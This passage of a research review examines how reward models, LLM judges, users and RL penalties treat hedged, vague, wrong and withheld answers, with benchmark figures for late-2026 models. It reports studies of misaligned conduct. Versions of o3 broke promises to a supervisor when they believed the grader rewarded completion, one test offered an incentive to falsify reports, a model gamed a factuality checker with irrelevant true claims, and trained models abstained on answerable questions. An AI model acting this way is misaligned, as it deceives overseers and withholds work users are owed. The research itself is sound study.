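Both repairs nonetheless improved calibration when used in training. Leng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A Llama-3 model answering directly had an error of 0.46 before reinforcement learning. The error rose to 0.55 after training with the original reward model on prompts that sometimes asked for confidence, but was 0.40 with the repaired reward model and 0.35 with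 the adjusted reward. A version of the first repair for models trained directly on preferences cut another model's error on the same test from 0.29 to 0.10.

The paper's evidence that ordinary RLHF damages calibration is less consistent than its evidence about reward models. Across two models, six question sets and two prompt styles, calibration error rose after ordinary RLHF in 11 of 24 comparisons and fell in 13. When the training prompts sometimes asked for a confidence score, it rose in 15 of the 24. A reward model's bias may affect a language model's stated confidence most when training gives the language model practice at stating it.

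Fein and colleagues repaired their reward models without retraining them. A reward model represents each text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for hedged and plain replies, and used the difference between the two averages as the hedging direction. They then subtracted the part of each text's list that lay along this direction before calculating the text's score.

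This moved all five reward models closer to the correct ranking, and their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. But it could not supply knowledge a model lacked. DeBERTa, the weakest of the five, still performed at about chance when choosing between a hedged correct answer and an unhedged wrong one.

A similar repair for statements of low, medium or high confidence had mixed results. It raised the correlation between the confidence that Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13. Skywork-Llama-8B's treatment of confidence apparently contained useful information as well as bias. Halving the strength of the repair avoided this loss. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the repaired scores, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

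### Automatic judges with an answer key

A judge that has the correct answer should not need to consider a reply's tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with five language models as judges. Each judge received a factual question, a reference answer and a reply, and had to mark the reply correct or incorrect. The test used 2,000 replies, each written in a plain form, a hedged form and a form that expressed certainty.

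The smallest Llama-3 judge accepted 95% of GPT-4's right answers in plain form but only 48% in hedged form. For wrong answers, the rates were 53% and 13%. It seemed to treat the hedge itself as evidence of error, even though it had the answer key. Hedging right answers made little difference to a larger Llama-3 model, which accepted 95% of plain ones and 92% of hedged ones. All five judges reacted to expressions of confidence to some degree, but larger models generally reacted less.

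In a second test, automatic judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, and most again showed a bias against hedges. When the researchers added hedges to a stronger model's outputs, the judges switched their preference to a weaker model in more than 30% of cases. Human judges, by contrast, based their verdicts on whether the answer was correct.

### Vague answers

Reward models treat vagueness differently. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write pairs of answers to 100 questions, most of them about research on language technology. One answer in each pair developed a few specific points, and the other touched briefly on many. The researchers asked for answers of roughly equal length so that reward models would not simply favour the longer one.

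Four reward models preferred the vague answer in about 61% of pairs on average, and they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Three language models used as judges also favoured vague answers more than people did. In one example, people chose an answer that described specific technical methods, while the reward models chose one that listed "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges" with little detail about either.

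The human judgements of vagueness in this comparison are less reliable than they look because the researchers did the judging. They hired outside raters for the other features they studied, such as length and jargon, but the vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge. They chose scientific questions because they considered a preference for vague answers a clear flaw there, so they probably expected the specific answers to be better. Their judgements agreed about 86% of the time, but they may have agreed partly because they shared this expectation.

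Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims are penalized less in training data because they are harder to prove false, which would make evasion safe. But they did not test whether annotators penalized vague claims less for this reason. Their vague answers also covered more topics, so the reward models may have been rewarding apparent breadth, or text that reads like a typical overview.

A reward model that favors one kind of vague answer may not favor another. An answer such as "exercise supports health and enhances well-being" makes many unspecific claims, while "a city in the south-east of the country" omits the one fact the user asked for. That omission is obvious when the question is short and factual, but a vague answer to an essay question may have no obvious gap.

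To reduce the bias, the researchers took comparisons in which neither response was vague, rewrote the losing response to make it vague, and trained the reward models to keep ranking it below the winner. With 1,000 such examples, the share of pairs in which the reward models preferred the vague answer fell by about 30 percentage points, and their disagreement with people fell by about 23 points. A combined correction for length, jargon and vagueness reduced the preference for vague answers from about 61% to 38.5% and lowered accuracy on RewardBench by about 0.9%. None of the examples had a general answer as the right one, so a model trained this way could learn to reward detail that the evidence does not support.

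These findings suggest that training could favour vagueness over admitted doubt. A model that drops "I'm not entirely sure" would usually gain reward, and a model that replaces a specific explanation with a broad one might gain too. Together, these changes would produce text that sounds confident but makes few specific claims. This could happen without an asymmetric penalty, because the reward models give higher scores to vagueness itself.

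No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of answer directly. The studies used different questions and versions of the reward models, so their percentages cannot be combined into a ranking. A direct test would score "It's a city in the south-east", "I think it's Canberra" and "I don't know" as replies to the same question, and repeat the comparison for questions that the reward model gets wrong.

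### How people use uncertain advice

Unlike annotators, users bear the consequences of relying on an answer. Zhou and colleagues studied this reliance with a trivia game in which an AI adviser answered questions about the capitals of little-known countries. In the first version, 25 participants saw only the opening of each reply and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on expressions of certainty about 90% of the time and on plain statements nearly as often, so they treated an answer without a hedge as a confident one. After a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

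In later versions, other participants played 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had decided well. Relying on a right answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1 point, and looking up the answer scored 0. One group had a well-calibrated adviser whose certain answers were right and whose hedged answers were wrong. This group made the best choice in 97% of rounds.

A second group saw five confident errors in the first 20 rounds, after which the adviser was well calibrated. A third group instead saw five correct answers that were unnecessarily hedged. The two groups' later decisions clearly differed.

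| Adviser's early fault | Good decisions in miscalibrated rounds | Good decisions in later, calibrated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five confident errors | 76% | 86% |
| Five hedged right answers | 66% | 98% |

Unnecessary hedging did more harm than confident errors at first, but only the confident errors continued to affect decisions after the adviser stopped making them. In the early rounds, participants relied on the overconfident adviser's certain answers 81% of the time, compared with 94% for the calibrated adviser. They also began to misread its hedges, relying on 9% of its hedged answers, all of which were wrong, compared with 3% in the version without feedback.

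Of the experiments on language models, this one comes closest to showing an asymmetric penalty among users. However, it measured decisions in a game rather than ratings of the adviser, and each group had only 25 members. The effect also depended on feedback, since participants who never learned the correct capitals would have had no reason to lose trust.

Hedges can help users avoid errors, but only if they appear on answers that are likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recorded puzzle sessions in which a person who could not see the AI's board told it which piece to place, and the AI reported what it had done. The study's 210 participants read these exchanges and said whether they would accept each move. About 36% of the moves were correct.

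The researchers compared five groups of participants. The first saw the AI's original message, and the second saw one that also described the chosen piece precisely. The third saw that description plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves, which the researchers could select because they knew the answers. The fourth saw hedges wherever the AI's own stated beliefs were most uncertain. The fifth saw the original message but could also see the board.

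The last column below assumes that accepting a right move gains 1 point and accepting a wrong one loses 1.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Net points per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | −22 |
| Precise description | 79% | 57% | −8 |
| Description and hedges on known errors | 74% | 36% | +3 |
| Description and hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | −10 |
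| Original message and visible board | 65% | 30% | +4 |

With the original message, participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Well-placed hedges were about as useful as seeing the board. Compared with the description alone, the AI's own hedges lowered acceptance of wrong moves but lowered acceptance of right moves even more. Of the 42 moves the AI hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong, hardly more than the 64% expected from hedging at random.

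Hedges may also have changed how participants treated the moves without them. When the AI did not hedge a wrong move, participants accepted it 62% of the time, compared with 56% when no message contained hedges. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it fits the idea that a reader who sees some hedges takes an unhedged message as more reliable. The overall differences between the AI's own hedges and the plain description were not statistically significant either, so the result does not prove that poorly targeted hedges are worse than none.

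Poelitz and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues found that hedges such as "I'm not sure" made users less confident in an AI's answers and less willing to accept them, without improving accuracy. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites work in which a hedged tone lowered trust and a confident tone raised it even for wrong answers.

These results do not show that people dislike uncertain advisers. Someone who looks up an answer after reading "I'm not sure" is using the hedge as intended and may be grateful for it. But a developer who counts accepted answers as successes would record the hedge as a failure. Training a model on that measure would teach it to sound certain even if users valued its hedges.

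### Whether the evaluator notices the error

Evaluators can punish a confident error only if they notice it. Otherwise, they reward it like a confident right answer. This may explain why confident errors do lasting damage in a game with feedback but seem to go unpunished in much of the preference data.

A small extension of the scoring rule shows how much checking matters. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 point to every answer that seems right and deducts L points for every error she notices. If she notices a share v of errors, a wrong answer earns (1 − v) − vL on average. The penalty that the model effectively faces is the negative of this:

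effective L = vL − (1 − v)

The table applies this to an evaluator who deducts 3 points for every error she notices. In the last column, she also gives half a point to a vague answer.

| Errors noticed | Effective error penalty | Confidence needed to beat "I don't know" | Confidence needed to beat a vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 75% | 88% |
| 75% | 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 75% |
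| 25% | 0 | 0% | 50% |

If an evaluator penalizes the errors she notices three times as heavily as she rewards correct answers, but rewards the errors she misses as if they were correct, she has to notice more than half of the errors for an error to lose more on average than a correct answer gains. If she notices only a quarter, errors score zero on average, so when abstaining also scores zero, any guess with some chance of being right beats it. In general, when the penalty is L times the reward, she has to notice more than 2/(1 + L) of the errors, which is one in five when L is 9.

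Better checking discourages bluffing, but it also makes vagueness more rewarding if the evaluator keeps giving credit for vague answers. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and is 80% sure it is Canberra. It will score higher on average by naming Canberra if the evaluator notices half the errors, but by saying "a city in the south-east" if the evaluator notices them all. The evaluator can prevent this by checking whether an answer supplies what the user asked for as well as whether it is true.

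The human evidence mostly fits this account. In the economists' laboratory game described earlier, evaluators always learned the truth, and they penalized an error three to four times as much as they rewarded a success. Brokerages can likewise compare analysts' forecasts with published earnings. In the puzzle study, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones until they had a precise description or could see the board. Seeing the board hardly changed how confident the AI sounded to them, so they were reacting to the error rather than to the AI's tone.

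The comparison between studies is still indirect. The annotators in Zhou and colleagues' datasets may have checked some answers and not others, and the datasets don't show which. An experimenter could isolate the effect of checking by showing raters the same plain and hedged answers, giving half the raters the answer key, and comparing how much each group rewards confident correct answers and punishes confident errors.

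Failure to detect errors explains the behaviour of reward models less well. If that were the only reason they scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged ones, the more accurate models should have shown less bias. Yet Fein and colleagues found a stronger bias in Skywork-Llama-8B than in DeBERTa, which was far less accurate on the general test. Skywork-Llama-8B also scored an unhedged right answer above its hedged form in at least 87% of cases on every question set, whether or not it could identify the right answer. A reward model may learn to penalise errors and hedges separately, so that a wrong answer scores low and its hedged form scores lower still.

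The difference matters for training because people see only a small share of the answers that a reward model scores. Even if raters penalised every confident error, the reward model could learn their preference for unhedged wording more strongly than their knowledge of the facts. Giving raters more time or better sources would then make their judgements fairer to hedged answers, but developers would still have to test the reward model.

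## Training experiments that make wrong answers cost more

Researchers can set the error penalty themselves, train a model under it and count how often the model abstains. This avoids the uncertainties of raters and reward models. Identifying which abstentions are strategic is harder, because an abstention is strategic only if the model was confident enough to justify answering under the penalty it was trained with.

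### Penalties that appear only in the prompt

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) began by testing whether models need training to respond to a penalty. They gave school mathematics problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA) to 11 leading models of 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the prompt, they told each model to maximise its expected score, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer.

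Most models hardly reacted to the penalties. No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical questions at any penalty, although the models got 6% to 36% of them wrong. With a 100-point penalty per error, even a model that is wrong 6% of the time averages about −5 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0. Abstentions also stayed close to zero on GSM8K.

GPQA was a partial exception. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of GPQA questions when the prompt stated no penalty and on 20.8% when the penalty for an error was 100 points. But at that penalty a model should be 99% sure before it answers, and none of the 11 models got more than about three-quarters of these questions right. These models were therefore not cautious enough on exam questions. Newer models may respond differently.

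### Penalties in the training reward

The researchers then built the penalty into a training method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The reward uses the same scale as the prompts, so a wrong answer loses L points. Replies in the wrong format also lose points. The model writes eight replies to each question, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Each run trained a copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, to solve logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The penalty for wrong answers was fixed within each run. With no penalty, the model answered about 15% of the puzzles incorrectly and almost never abstained. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 cut errors to below 2%, and the models trained at these penalties abstained on 60–95% of hard puzzles but only 5–10% of easy ones. At a penalty of 10, errors fell below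 1%, and at 20 the model abstained on every puzzle.

The same method worked on less artificial tasks. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, which contains competition problems, and for Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, which contains multiple-choice medical questions. The researchers reported only the abstention rate for the medical model trained at a penalty of 10.

| Penalty L | MATH: right | Wrong | No answer | MedMCQA: right | Wrong | No answer |
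|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | – | – | 99.6% |

Training can therefore turn an error penalty into abstentions, which is one of the four conditions of the hypothesis. The penalty had this effect only when it was part of the reward. When the researchers told the medical model, before its penalty training, that an error would lose 5 points instead of 1, its abstention rate fell from 6.6% to 5.9%.

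Abstaining on 93% of questions is reasonable for a model that knows only half the answers and must be 83% sure before it replies. When each wrong answer carries a penalty of 5, the medical model trained with that penalty gains about 1.6 points per hundred questions. The model trained with a penalty of 2 answers three times as many questions and would lose about 10 points per hundred under the same scoring.

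### Whether the models abstained on the right questions

To check whether the abstentions were justified, Mohamadi and colleagues took the problems on which each penalised model abstained in at least half of its 16 attempts and measured how often the model trained without a penalty solved them. The table gives the results for MATH, where the unpenalised model solved 88.5% of all 2,538 problems.

| Penalty L | Confidence threshold | Problems with mostly abstentions | Unpenalised model right on these | Unpenalised model right on those added at this penalty |
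|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 154 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 67% | 200 | 41% | 68% |
| 5 | 83% | 321 | 55% | 77% |
| 10 | 91% | 878 | 75% | 87% |

In every row, the unpenalised model's success rate on the abstained problems is below the confidence threshold, so abstaining was on average the better choice. The last column, calculated from the researchers' figures, is a stricter test because it covers only the problems that the model began abstaining on at each higher penalty. It assumes that each model also abstained on every problem that the model in the row above did. The unpenalised model solved these added problems 68%, 77% and 87% of the time, close to the thresholds of 67%, 83% and 91%. The models seem to have started abstaining at roughly the point where their penalty made it worthwhile.

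These averages may hide some problems that the unpenalised model always solves. The unpenalised model is also a separately trained copy, so its success rate is only an estimate of what the penalised model would have achieved. Asking the penalised model for its best guess would have been a more direct test.

At a penalty of 10, abstaining prevented about 216 wrong answers but also lost about 660 right ones. That is a good trade if an error loses ten points, but a bad one for someone like the quiz player described earlier.

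The results on the puzzles were less favourable. The model trained at a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% of them and abstained on 19.5%. When the researchers repeated each puzzle until the model answered, up to 64 times, it solved 92.5% and abstained on 0.5%. About 15 of the 19 extra answers per hundred puzzles were therefore right, although at this penalty a 50% chance of being right is enough to justify answering. The model may have been too cautious, or it may really have got stuck on the first attempt and succeeded later because each repetition starts a new line of reasoning.

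### Examples from single puzzles

Mohamadi and colleagues also describe individual puzzles, which they chose as illustrations. Each percentage comes from repeated attempts at a single puzzle, so it does not show how common such cases are.

On one hard puzzle, the unpenalised model was right in 40.6% of attempts and wrong in 48.4%. The model trained at a penalty of 1 was wrong in only 7.8% and abstained in 70.3%, which is useful caution. On another puzzle, the unpenalised model was right every time, but the model trained at a penalty of 10 abstained in 71.9% of attempts. In one abstention, it made the same opening deductions as the unpenalised model, then stopped and cited the time spent and the problem's complexity. The model trained at the lowest penalty, 1, was also too cautious on a third puzzle. It abstained in 53.1% of attempts, while the unpenalised model solved the puzzle in 84.4%.

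The researchers read the explanations in 44 abstentions. In 59%, the stated reason was that the puzzle was taking too much time or effort, and in 23% that it was too hard. The reasons were similar whether or not a less cautious model could solve the puzzle, so a user could not tell from the explanation whether the abstention was necessary.

### Points for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied the reward for abstaining instead of the penalty for errors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. Their main reward uses the same scale with an error penalty of 1, so it is symmetric.

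They also trained one version that earned half a point for abstaining and another that lost half a point. These rewards are equivalent to error penalties of 3 and one third, respectively, using the conversion described earlier for partial credit.

| Points for abstaining | Equivalent penalty L | Confidence threshold | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
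| 0 | 1 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues call the abstentions in the last row excessive. The model in that row gave 6.1 fewer right answers and 3.6 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the model in the middle row. If its extra abstentions replaced those answers, about 63% of the replaced answers would have been right. That is below the 75% threshold set by its reward, so the extra abstentions were justified under that reward. They are excessive only under the symmetric score that the researchers used to compare the models.

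On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the main reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. The model therefore often abstains when it lacks the answer, but the set contains too few questions it can answer to test whether it also abstains on those.

R-Tuning, which has no error penalty, trains a model to imitate "I don't know" on questions that it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. Wei and colleagues used it on the same factual questions and then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The original model solved 83.0% of the problems, and the model trained with the main reward solved 84.6%. The R-Tuned model solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. Some of those abstentions may have been honest, because this kind of training also seems to have damaged the model's mathematical ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same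 data, with no examples of abstention, cut the share of solved problems to 16.3%.

### Collapse into constant abstention

A model that always abstains may still be doing the best it can. No medical model in the Reinforced Hesitation experiments was right on more than 87% of the MedMCQA questions it chose to answer. At a penalty of 10, a model would have needed to be right on 91% of its answers to break even, so the model that abstained on 99.6% of the questions had little to gain by answering.

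The puzzle model trained at a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle, even though a higher-scoring policy existed. With a deduction of 20 points per error, the model trained at 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, whereas constant abstention scores 0. The training algorithm probably could not move the model away from abstention because it compares replies to the same question. Once all eight replies are "I don't know", they all score 0, and there is no better reply to reinforce.

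The model trained at 10 nearly ended up the same way. About a quarter of the way through training, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. Stopping then would have produced a model that abstained on almost everything. By the end of training, it abstained on only about 10% of the easy puzzles but still on more than 95% of the hard ones.

An unreliable grader can also train a model to abstain on almost every question. The TruthRL experiments normally used a language model to check answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule-based checker and kept the penalty at 1, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. They attribute the difference to the language-model checker's better handling of partly correct answers and subtle errors.

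Some arithmetic shows how a strict checker can have this effect. Suppose it accepts only a share g of right answers, perhaps because it rejects "Canberra, Australia" when the key says "Canberra". A model with probability p of being right then has a probability of only g × p of earning the point, so answering is worthwhile only when

p > t/g

where t is the usual confidence threshold. If t is 50% and the checker accepts 60% of right answers, the model needs to be 83% sure. If the checker accepts fewer than half, even a model that is certain should abstain. Errors that an evaluator overlooks make the effective penalty smaller, while right answers that it fails to recognise make it larger. A model trained in this way would say "I don't know" to questions it could answer, which is strategic caution even though the stated penalty is symmetric.

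Exact-match checkers can mark correct answers wrong. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) examined 62 replies that such a checker had marked wrong. A human reviewer, working from labels that ChatGPT had proposed, judged 40 of them right. The sample was not random, so it does not give the checker's overall error rate.

### One model for several thresholds

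A developer whose users face different stakes would want one model that adjusts its caution to each request. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on MATH with a penalty that varied by question and appeared in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the models trained separately. It behaved much like a model trained at the average penalty of 3.6, so users with different stakes would get nearly the same degree of caution.

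In a study published in October 2026, Terven and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Each prompt stated a confidence threshold t. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention scored 0, which creates the same incentive as an error penalty of t/(1 − t). They trained the model at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested it at 65% and 85%.

In one version, the reward used the threshold stated in the prompt. In another, the stated threshold varied but the reward always used 75%. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% lowered the share of questions answered by about 2 percentage points in both versions, so matching the reward to the prompt did not visibly improve control over the answer rate.

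The reward itself may explain part of the difficulty. The algorithm learns only from differences in score between sampled replies to the same question. If all the replies are answers, changing the threshold t shifts every score by the same amount, so those differences stay the same. The threshold can influence training directly only when some replies answer and others abstain.

The researchers also tried a selector, a copy of the model trained to judge whether the original model's answer was right. The system showed the answer only if the selector's estimate exceeded the threshold. The table gives average results at the two test thresholds on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open.

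| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Errors among answers | Average score | NQ-Open: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Trained, reward follows prompt | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Trained, reward fixed at 75% | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | −0.077 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

Terven and colleagues did not check what the model would have said when it abstained, but their figures allow an estimate of how often it would have been right. The version whose reward followed the prompt gave about 52 fewer answers per hundred TriviaQA questions than the untrained model. If training changed only the decision to answer, roughly 24 of those missing answers would have been right and 28 wrong. That 46% success rate is below both test thresholds, so most of this caution was useful.

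The trained model could have chosen better which answers to withhold. The selector let through about 26 right answers and 4 or 5 wrong ones per hundred questions, while the trained model gave about 21 or 22 right and 6 wrong. So a copy of the same model could learn to recognise some reliable answers that the trained model withheld. The comparison slightly favours the selector, which learned from about four times as many questions. Results for the trained versions also varied considerably across three repetitions.

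On NQ-Open, every method in the table scored worse than a model that always abstained would have. These models still answered too often for the thresholds in their prompts, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

### Long answers that keep to safe facts

In a long answer, a model can avoid errors without ever saying "I don't know", simply by leaving out the claims it is unsure of. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions that call for several paragraphs. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. The basic reward was

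F/(T + 1)

where T is the number of claims and F the number that the checker found to be supported.

Under this reward, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's probability of being supported exceeds the current score, F/(T + 1). An answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 0.9, so a tenth claim is worth adding only if the model is more than 90% sure of it. If only four of the nine are supported, the threshold falls to 40%. A doubtful detail therefore lowers the expected score more when the rest of the answer is accurate. A safe generality is nearly always worth adding.

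Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding accuracy alone leads to shorter, less detailed answers, but their comparison shows a different problem. The table's last column gives how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitating the model's most accurate answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
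| Reward for accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reward for accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reward for accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Imitation reduced the number of supported claims in the answers by about a quarter. Reinforcement learning with the accuracy reward increased the number of supported claims, but the answers did worse with the judge. Adding a reward for detail made them do worse still, and the researchers found that the model was padding them with true general statements that had little to do with the question.

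In an early run, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The checker rewarded this evasion because it counted true claims regardless of whether they answered the question. Nobody tested whether the model knew more about Wildes, so the example does not show that it was hiding knowledge. Adding a small bonus when a language-model judge preferred the new answer to the original model's answer largely solved the problem, but lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

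### Acting on beliefs about the grader

In these experiments, the penalty changed behaviour by changing which answers training reinforced. A model might also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them in situations its training never covered. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

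The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, even though keeping the promise meant failing the task.

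| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when its developer wanted something else. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, had a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance of influence among users, the company's leadership and the law changed much less. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

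The researchers used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preference in a prompt may suspect a test and change its behavior. Their result does not conflict with the finding that models ignored penalties stated in a prompt, because a model may disregard such a statement and still act on what it learned about graders during training.

None of these tests involved hedging or abstention. If the tendency extends to them, a model that believed its grader punished confident errors might abstain even when it could answer correctly and the user had asked for a best guess. Researchers could test this with the same method. One copy would read that the grader punishes confident errors while users want best guesses, and the other would read the reverse. They would then compare how often each copy abstained on questions that both could answer. The tendency could also produce bluffing in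 a model that believed its grader gave no credit for "I don't know".

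## Abstention, hedging and evasion in released models

In the training experiments, researchers set the error penalty and then counted abstentions. Companies rarely publish the rewards used to train their released models, so outsiders have to start by measuring how often a model is right, how often it is wrong and how often it gives no answer.

### Right, wrong and missing answers in late 2026

The most useful figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and abstentions score zero. The error penalty L is therefore 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure.

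In October 2026 the company moved to version 1.1, a revised set of 3,000 questions that leaves out those that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a language model grades each reply as right, wrong, partly right or not attempted. Hedged answers have no separate grade, so "I think it's Canberra" presumably counts as right. "A city in the south-east" would be partly right at best and would gain no points.

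The company also reports a hallucination rate. This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, the rest being partial answers and abstentions. If N is the net score and h the hallucination rate, the percentage of right answers is

R = (N + 100h)/(1 + h)

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must answer about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it must answer about 22% incorrectly. The last two rows of the table use rates that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September for the original questions. Scores on the two question sets are not comparable.

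| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Version 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Version 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65% | 22% | 13% |

(Rounding makes the first row add up to 101%.) Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model of this kind. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a successor in November.

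On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 therefore scores higher only if a wrong answer loses less than about half of what a right answer gains. If a wrong answer lost three times what a right answer gains, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. The difference matters to users who don't check answers, because Gemini 4 Carbon is right about 93% of the time when it gives a definite answer, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1.

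Gemini 4 Argon is the most cautious model near the top of these rankings, with a hallucination rate of only 4%. Its net score is not among the three highest, so it is at most 46. By the formula above, Argon answers at most about 48% of questions correctly and gives a partial answer or none on at least about half.

That could be excessive caution or ignorance. If Argon knows as much as Carbon but withholds more, it gives up at least 10 right answers per hundred questions to avoid two or three errors. That trade is worthwhile only for a user to whom an error matters at least four times as much as a right answer. If Argon knows less than Carbon, many of its abstentions may be honest. The published rates fit either explanation, and a test that made Argon guess would help distinguish them.

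### A ranking with an asymmetric penalty

Most popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, which encourages guessing. The Intelligence Index, the ranking of models for which Artificial Analysis is best known, partly departs from this. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 of its 100 points:

points = 10 × (share right) + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

The effect depends on how a model already answers. Suppose a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results answers one more question per hundred instead of abstaining. It gains about 0.09 points if the answer is right and loses about 0.12 if it is wrong. The error penalty is therefore about 1.4 times the gain, so answering raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 58% sure.

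With its current results, Fable 5.1 would gain nothing by answering a question it now skips, even if it were certain of the answer. Turning an abstention into a right answer would gain it 0.10 points for accuracy but lose it about 0.11 for hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it rises when there is one fewer such question and the number of wrong answers stays the same. Turning an abstention into a wrong answer would lose it 0.16 points.

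A developer who trained a model only for this part of the index would therefore have a reason to make it abstain more than the net score justifies. This incentive is probably weak, because most of the index measures tasks such as coding and business work, where a model gains nothing by declining. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions that contributes another 10 points, gives credit only for right answers.

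### Changes from one release to the next

Recent Claude models have abstained less with successive releases, whereas they should abstain more if penalties for errors were steadily making models more cautious. On the original questions, Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4%, compared with 87.8% for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions than Fable 5, so its net score was unchanged. A user who loses more from an error than she gains from a right answer would have been slightly better off with Fable 5.

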